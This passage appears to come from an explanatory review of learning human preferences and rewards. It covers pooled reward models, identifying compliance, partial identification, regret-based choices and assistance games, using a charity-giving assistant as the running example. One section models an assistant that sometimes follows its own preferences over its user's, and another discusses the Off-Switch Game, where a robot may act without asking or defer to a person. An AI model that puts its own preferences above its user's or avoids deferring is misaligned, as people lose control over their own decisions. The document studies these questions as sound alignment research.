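Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the general result in 2023. They called anything unrecorded that affects preferences, including who the rater is, "hidden context". *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates their theorem that, with unlimited data, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count. In the example, this voting rule gives the same ranking as the last column of the table. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the rule can rank another option above one that beats every other option head to head, as it did with A.

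If every group prefers one answer to another, the pooled model also ranks that answer higher, given unlimited data. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that, in practice, a reward model is trained on only a small sample of possible comparisons and has to generalise across prompts, so it may not follow the Borda rule exactly.

More recent methods aim to distinguish between different people's preferences. *MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single reward with several Bradley-Terry models, whose weights depend on the prompt. *AllotNet* (2026) models judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid, and weights several sets of values according to recorded characteristics. It argues that a single reward fitted to people from many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether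 a model can infer a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons.

To check such methods, researchers need records of how different people judged the same answers, but *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that these records are scarce. In one well-known dataset, only one person rated each conversation, and another gives combined scores without identifying the raters. In a third, crowdworkers and experts both rated 10,461 pairs of answers. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs, but their ratings produced the same ranking of the six language models that wrote the answers, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have thought that the groups wanted the same things.

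### Choices an AI makes for someone

Rawat describes methods of producing training data in which a language model, instead of a person, compares the answers, sometimes by following a list of written principles. Its choices then reflect the principles and the model that applied them. As assistants start to buy, book and donate for people, records of the assistants' choices will raise a similar problem.

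Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an assistant that sometimes follows its user's preferences and sometimes its own. Each option x has a positive weight u(x) for the user and v(x) for the AI, and each of them picks options in proportion to these weights, which is another way to write logit choice. The assistant picks x from a menu with probability

P(x) = α × u(x) / Σu + (1 − α) × v(x) / Σv

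where each sum covers the options on the menu. The share α measures compliance, meaning how often the assistant follows the user. Alignment is a separate matter of how similar u and v are.

An analyst who sees only the assistant's choices can't tell which set of weights is the user's and which is the AI's. An assistant that follows the user 75% of the time behaves exactly like one that follows her 25% of the time with the two sets of weights swapped. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options, the choices almost always identify both sets of weights, provided the odds between some pair of options change with the menu. The analyst can then measure how much the user and the AI disagree, but can't tell which of them prefers the food bank.

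The user's own choices solve this problem if they differ from the assistant's. We can apply an example from Suleymanov to three charities. When all three are available, the woman picks the food bank 1/2 of the time, the shelter 1/3 and the museum 1/6, while the assistant picks each 1/3 of the time. Without the museum, she picks the food bank 3/5 of the time and the assistant picks it 7/15.

To find α, we can try a value, subtract her part of the assistant's choices and see whether the rest could come from one fixed set of weights. With α = 1/2 and all three charities on the menu, the AI's own probability of picking the food bank is

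(1/3 − 1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/6

The same calculation gives 1/3 for the shelter, so the odds of the food bank against the shelter are 1 to 2. Without the museum, the assistant's own probabilities for the two are 1/3 and 2/3, which are also odds of 1 to 2. No other α makes the odds agree. The assistant therefore follows her half the time, and its own weights for the food bank, shelter and museum are 1, 2 and 3, the reverse of her ranking.

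If an assistant's choices match a person's exactly, we can't tell whether it shares her preferences or has different ones and always defers to her. The difference would matter if the assistant later became less compliant, because one that shared her preferences would still choose well.

Suleymanov's method assumes that α and both sets of weights stay fixed from menu to menu. This may not hold for the AI. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that language models' rankings of 15 countries on six traits shifted significantly when the models were deployed in different contexts. An analyst who combined choices from several contexts could mistake such a shift for a change in compliance.

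### Comparisons that could reveal autonomy or procedures

Ordinary comparisons can't show how much a rater values choosing for herself, because she does the choosing in every comparison, and the value she places on that is the same whichever answer she picks. A preference about who decides or about procedure can affect her pick only if the two answers differ in that respect.

Developers could write such pairs on purpose. The table adapts the earlier tests to answers from the woman's assistant.

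| Two answers to compare | What her pick could reveal | How to remove the main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends £20 to the food bank, or asks first and sends it if she agrees | Whether she wants to decide about giving | Use a gift that she would otherwise be indifferent about making, and confirm that it will arrive |
| The assistant picks one of two charities, or lets her pick | Whether she wants to choose the charity | Use charities she ranks equally, and tell her which one the assistant would pick |
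| The assistant picks one of two charities by its own judgement, or by drawing lots | Whether she cares how it decides | Make sure that each charity has the same chance either way, and that she believes it |

An answer that asks for permission is likely to be more polite than one that doesn't, so the pairs should include blunt requests for permission and polite announcements. Otherwise, a reward model could learn to reward politeness regardless of who decides.

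Existing logs may contain few useful pairs. People who like to make their own decisions may ask an assistant for advice, while people who are happy to delegate ask it to act. The first group would then rarely see the assistant act, so ratings of answers in which it does would come mainly from people who don't mind. This would violate unconfoundedness and positivity, and make a wish for autonomy look rarer than it is.

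It also matters whose decision the answers are about. A paid rater who reads about someone else's £20 loses no control over her own money when the assistant sends it. Her pick may show what she thinks an assistant ought to do, but it is weak evidence of what she would pay to decide for herself. Picks by the woman whose money it is would be better evidence, especially if the assistant carried out one of her picks, chosen at random.

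### Are preferences the right target?

Choosing these pairs required an idea of what autonomy is. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about values in general. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, so somebody has to select a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher must already understand that a conflict between honesty and kindness would be informative.

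They also argue that preferences mix values with impulses, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. A ranking doesn't record her reasons, so it gives little guidance in new situations. They propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values support one another. One existing method is to interview people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice, and to try to separate this from political slogans.

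*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against using preferences either to describe people or as a target for AI systems. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change with time and context. In the paper's view, an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on these standards.

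The review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* suggests that most researchers have not taken up such alternatives. It examined 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. These figures are approximate, since annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The sample also probably overstates how common it is to learn from human preferences or feedback, because the reviewers searched for papers that cited four well-known ones, three of which are about that approach.

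The critics are right that a record of choices, such as the woman's usual gifts, often can't separate a value from social pressure. But replacing preferences with another target doesn't remove this problem. If the woman tells an interviewer that she acts out of compassion, she may be describing what guides her or saying what sounds good. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that long conversations with an AI system make it hard to distinguish views people already held from suggestions they merely accepted. The same could happen in an interview by a language model. Anyone who claims to have found her values this way still has to say what else could have produced the same answers, and what rules it out.

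Standards for social roles may sometimes be easier to identify. People could agree that an assistant should ask before it spends their money, and developers could follow that rule without knowing whether each person cares about autonomy, distrusts the assistant or wants to avoid mistakes. Their reasons matter when the rule doesn't settle what to do, such as when the woman is too ill to answer. People who agreed on the rule because they feared mistakes may be content for the assistant to send her usual £20, while those who want to make their own decisions may not.

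## Decide what to do when several preferences fit

An assistant has to act on Friday even if it can't tell why the woman gives. Suppose the earlier tests have left three possible explanations: pure altruism, warm glow and a wish for choice autonomy. Before choosing between them, the assistant can check whether the same act is best under all three.

Sometimes all three explanations support the same action. If the assistant moves her spare money into savings each week, all three imply that it should leave £20 in her current account for the food bank. The remaining uncertainty then does no harm, as in Skalse and colleagues' framework. The assistant can also drop any option that is worse than another under all three explanations. For example, a single click is better than a ten-question form whatever her reasons for giving.

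### Predictions that don't depend on the true preference

In economics, a counterfactual is a prediction of what people would do if something changed. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows when every reward function that fits past behaviour gives the same counterfactual.

The commuter's behaviour fitted both the park reward, which gives her 2 for being in the park, and the departure reward, which gives her 1.8 for setting off. Suppose the gate is always open and her employer pays a bonus worth 1.2 for taking the bus. The gap between her options falls from 1.8 to 0.6 under both rewards, so both predict that she will go through the park on 65% of mornings. If the council instead doubles any reward she gets from being in the park, the park reward predicts 97%, but the departure reward still predicts 86% because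 it gives her nothing for being there. Her behaviour reveals the gap, which is enough to predict the effect of the bonus, but predicting the effect of the doubling also requires knowing how much reward she gets from being in the park, which her behaviour doesn't reveal.

| Change | Do all the rewards that fit predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Add a known amount to the reward for an option | Yes |
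| Remove an option, leaving the results of the others unchanged | Yes |
| Change rewards by a percentage that differs between options | No |
| Change what actions lead to | Only in special cases |
| Add an option | Only if its rewards and results combine those of existing options in a particular way |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a firm that pays 9 to enter a market and 5.5 per period to operate, and gets 10 back when it leaves. An analyst who sets the exit payment to zero by convention estimates an entry cost of −0.5, while one who sets the operating cost to zero estimates 113.5. Both models fit the firm's behaviour perfectly and correctly predict that a subsidy of 0.9 would raise its chance of entering when demand is low from 73% to 80%. A subsidy of 10% of the entry cost is really the same 0.9, but the first analyst predicts that entry would fall slightly, and the second predicts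 that it would rise to almost 100%.

They found a similar contrast in data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. One estimate set part of the reward for not planting to zero by convention, and another used land resale prices to avoid doing so. Both implied that a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 5.7%. For a change resembling a fertiliser tax, the first predicted 32% more cropland and the second 16% less. They attribute these opposite predictions to setting the reward to zero, which hides the benefit of leaving land fallow for a year.

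The data may also identify what people would do without identifying how much better off they would be. Lars van der Laan, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that an analyst can still compare the welfare from two plans in an unchanged environment by treating the logarithms of the choice probabilities as rewards. For the commuter, these logarithms aren't her real rewards, but they give the correct gap of 1.8 between the park and the bus. The method still works if somebody removes an option and she chooses the best of the rest. It generally fails if the discount factor or the results of actions change. For example, if the gate is open half the time, the logarithms still give a gap of 1.8, while the park reward gives 0.9.

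A stay in hospital removes the option of giving in person. Suppose the woman previously gave in person in 70% of weeks, let the assistant send the money in 20% and gave nothing in 10%. Under the logit model, having the money sent remains twice as likely as giving nothing, so she would want it sent about 67% of the time. This prediction doesn't require knowing why she gives. It would be too low if she had let the assistant send the money only in weeks when the collection box was closed, because she would then want it sent whenever she couldn't reach the box.

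When the candidate preferences predict different numbers, an analyst can still report the range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* that the possible values of a single number, such as an average effect on welfare, form an interval whose ends an analyst can calculate.

### Comparing regrets

The three explanations lead to different answers about whether the assistant should start giving the £20 automatically once the woman is home. The table gives illustrative scores for how good each option would be for her under each explanation. The regret, in brackets, is the difference between that score and the best score under the same explanation.

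| Option | Pure altruism | Warm glow | Choice autonomy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give automatically | 10 (0) | 2 (6) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| Ask for one-click confirmation | 9 (1) | 7 (1) | 8 (1) | 1 |
| Leave it to her | 6 (4) | 8 (0) | 9 (0) | 4 |

Asking for confirmation has the smallest worst-case regret, although it isn't the best option under any of the explanations. An assistant that acted as if one explanation were true would therefore never ask for confirmation.

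The comparison assumes that a point is worth the same in every column, which her choices between these options can't establish. If we multiply the altruism scores by ten, they still describe the same preference, but the regrets in that column become 0, 10 and 40. Automatic giving then has the smallest worst-case regret, at 9. The decision therefore depends on how we normalise the scores. Scoring each option by what she would pay for it gives the columns a common unit, provided a pound matters equally to her under each explanation.

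### Adding probabilities

If the assistant knows how likely each explanation is, it can compare average scores instead. If all three are equally likely, the averages are 4 for automatic giving, 8 for confirmation and 7.7 for leaving it to her. If altruism is 90% likely and the others are 5% each, automatic giving has the highest average, 9.1, compared with 8.85 for confirmation. If altruism is only 10% likely and the others are 45% each, leaving it to her has the highest average, 8.25, compared with 7.65 for confirmation.

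These probabilities are called a prior. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' estimates of how many students were altruists might help set them, but the estimates concern books for a child and don't cover autonomy.

Giving every possibility the same probability isn't neutral either, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. Suppose a commuter can take a bus or either of two paths through a park. If all values for the three routes are equally likely, there is a two-thirds chance that one of the paths is best, so the prior favours the park before anyone has seen her travel. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that make every complete plan equally likely. A plan here specifies whether she goes to the park and which path she would take if she did, so she goes to the park in half of the plans. Both priors are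 conventions, and the choice between them can change what an assistant does.

Worst-case methods avoid probabilities, but they require the analyst to limit the size of rewards. Without a limit, the possible loss is infinite whatever the assistant does, and Lazzati and Metelli see no clear reason to prefer one limit to another. They also consider the worst case too cautious for some purposes. An assistant that guarded against every remote possibility might never do anything useful.

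### Limiting the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the worst-case comparison into a general method. Each piece of feedback excludes some reward functions. For example, if someone prefers one journey to another, the analyst drops every reward function that gives the second journey a higher total. The analyst then defines a loss for the decision at hand and chooses the act whose largest loss over the remaining reward functions is smallest.

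They call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that decision. If the loss is more than the user can accept, the assistant needs more feedback or must settle for a weaker guarantee. The same feedback may be informative enough for one decision but not another.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, is limited to estimating how much someone prefers one plan to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that fit the feedback and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate people's behaviour from samples. They prove that with enough data, the error is very likely to be at most the uninformativeness plus a small margin chosen in advance. The data and computing time required grow at a manageable (polynomial) rate with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that at least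 one reward function satisfies all the feedback with some room to spare.

The paper's only experiment tests Rob-ReL in a small simulation. Alice values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2 on a three-lane road. Rob-ReL has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the answers that fitted the feedback ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An analyst who picked any reward function that fitted the feedback could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

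The range includes negative numbers, so the feedback didn't show which plan Alice preferred. The method halved the worst possible error and showed how large it could still be, but Alice would need to give more feedback for most purposes.

### When another question is worth asking

With equal probabilities, the assistant's best average score is 8. If it knew the woman's true preference, it could choose the best option each time and average (10 + 8 + 9)/3 = 9. A perfectly reliable answer is therefore worth 1 point a week. The answer only has to show whether she is a pure altruist, because leaving it to her is best under both of the other explanations.

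An unreliable answer is worth less. Suppose she correctly says whether she is a pure altruist 80% of the time. If she says yes, the probability that she is one rises to 67%, which is too low for the assistant to give automatically, so it asks for confirmation as before. If she says no, the assistant leaves the gift to her. Her answer raises the average score by a third of a point a week, to 8.33. If the time and annoyance of being asked take 5 points off her score, the question is worth asking once if the answer will hold for a year, but not if it will hold for only a month.

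Assistance games build this reasoning into the design of an AI system. In the version that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a person and a robot act together to maximize the person's reward, which only the person knows. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the best solution may involve the person teaching and the robot actively learning. A person who acts as she would alone may therefore get a worse result for the pair. But if she acts to teach, an assistant that treats her action as an ordinary choice will misread it. If the woman cancels one transfer to show that she wants to be consulted, she may not object to that particular gift.

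*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows why uncertainty can be a reason to defer. In the paper, a robot can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. Suppose there is a 70% chance that sending the £20 is worth 4 to the woman and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Sending it without asking is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant lets her decide and she always decides correctly, the average rises to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the money is sent only when she wants it to be.

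If she decides wrongly more than about 39% of the time, the assistant does better by sending the money without asking. Asking also loses its advantage if the assistant becomes certain that the gift is worth 4, because it then expects to learn nothing from her answer.

Such games have been hard to solve when there are many possible goals. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach. AssistanceZero gave effective help in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

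### When the true preference isn't on the list

All of these methods can fail if a wrong model of behaviour has excluded the true preference, and even a small error in the model can have a large effect. Rob-ReL's guarantee assumes that the true reward function is among those that remain. Suppose a careless answer from Alice had narrowed the range to between −0.6 and −0.2. The mistake would make the result look more reliable, because the algorithm would return −0.4 and report an error of at most 0.2, when the real error was 0.79.

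The woman might be a reluctant giver, who gives only because refusing makes her feel guilty. Suppose that for such a person automatic giving scores 2, asking for confirmation scores 1 and leaving it to her scores 9. Asking for confirmation would then score 8 points less than the best option, although it had seemed never to score more than 1 point less.

Asking her might make things worse. Of the three explanations on the assistant's list, only altruism would make her want automatic giving, so if she agrees, the assistant will conclude that she is an altruist. But a reluctant giver might also agree, to avoid seeming mean. The assistant would then be certain of the wrong explanation and unlikely to ask again.

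One response is to widen the list. With the reluctant giver included, the largest regrets are 9 for automatic giving, 8 for confirmation and 4 for leaving it to her, so the assistant should leave it to her. For demonstrations, Rob-ReL similarly lets the analyst assume that a person's behaviour falls short of the best by up to a chosen amount. A larger allowance is less likely to exclude the truth but leaves a wider range of answers. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every reward function fits if the analyst assumes nothing about people's mistakes. The worst case then gives no useful guidance.

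Another response is to test assumptions against new evidence. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used land prices to test the convention about the reward for not planting, and they rejected it. Their test itself assumed that the price of a field equals its value to the owner. The assistant could instead test whether its list predicts the woman's behaviour in a changed situation, for example by not mentioning the food bank for a month. Altruism, warm glow and autonomy all predict that she will still give on most Fridays. If she stops, the assistant should doubt its whole list, although she may have forgotten. If she carries on, she probably isn't a reluctant giver, but she may still be giving to impress her neighbour.

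Until it has run such tests, the assistant can prefer actions it can undo. While she is in hospital and too ill to answer, it could put £20 aside each week, then ask her when she recovers what to do with the money. If she turns out to be an altruist, this caution will have delayed her money reaching the food bank by several weeks.
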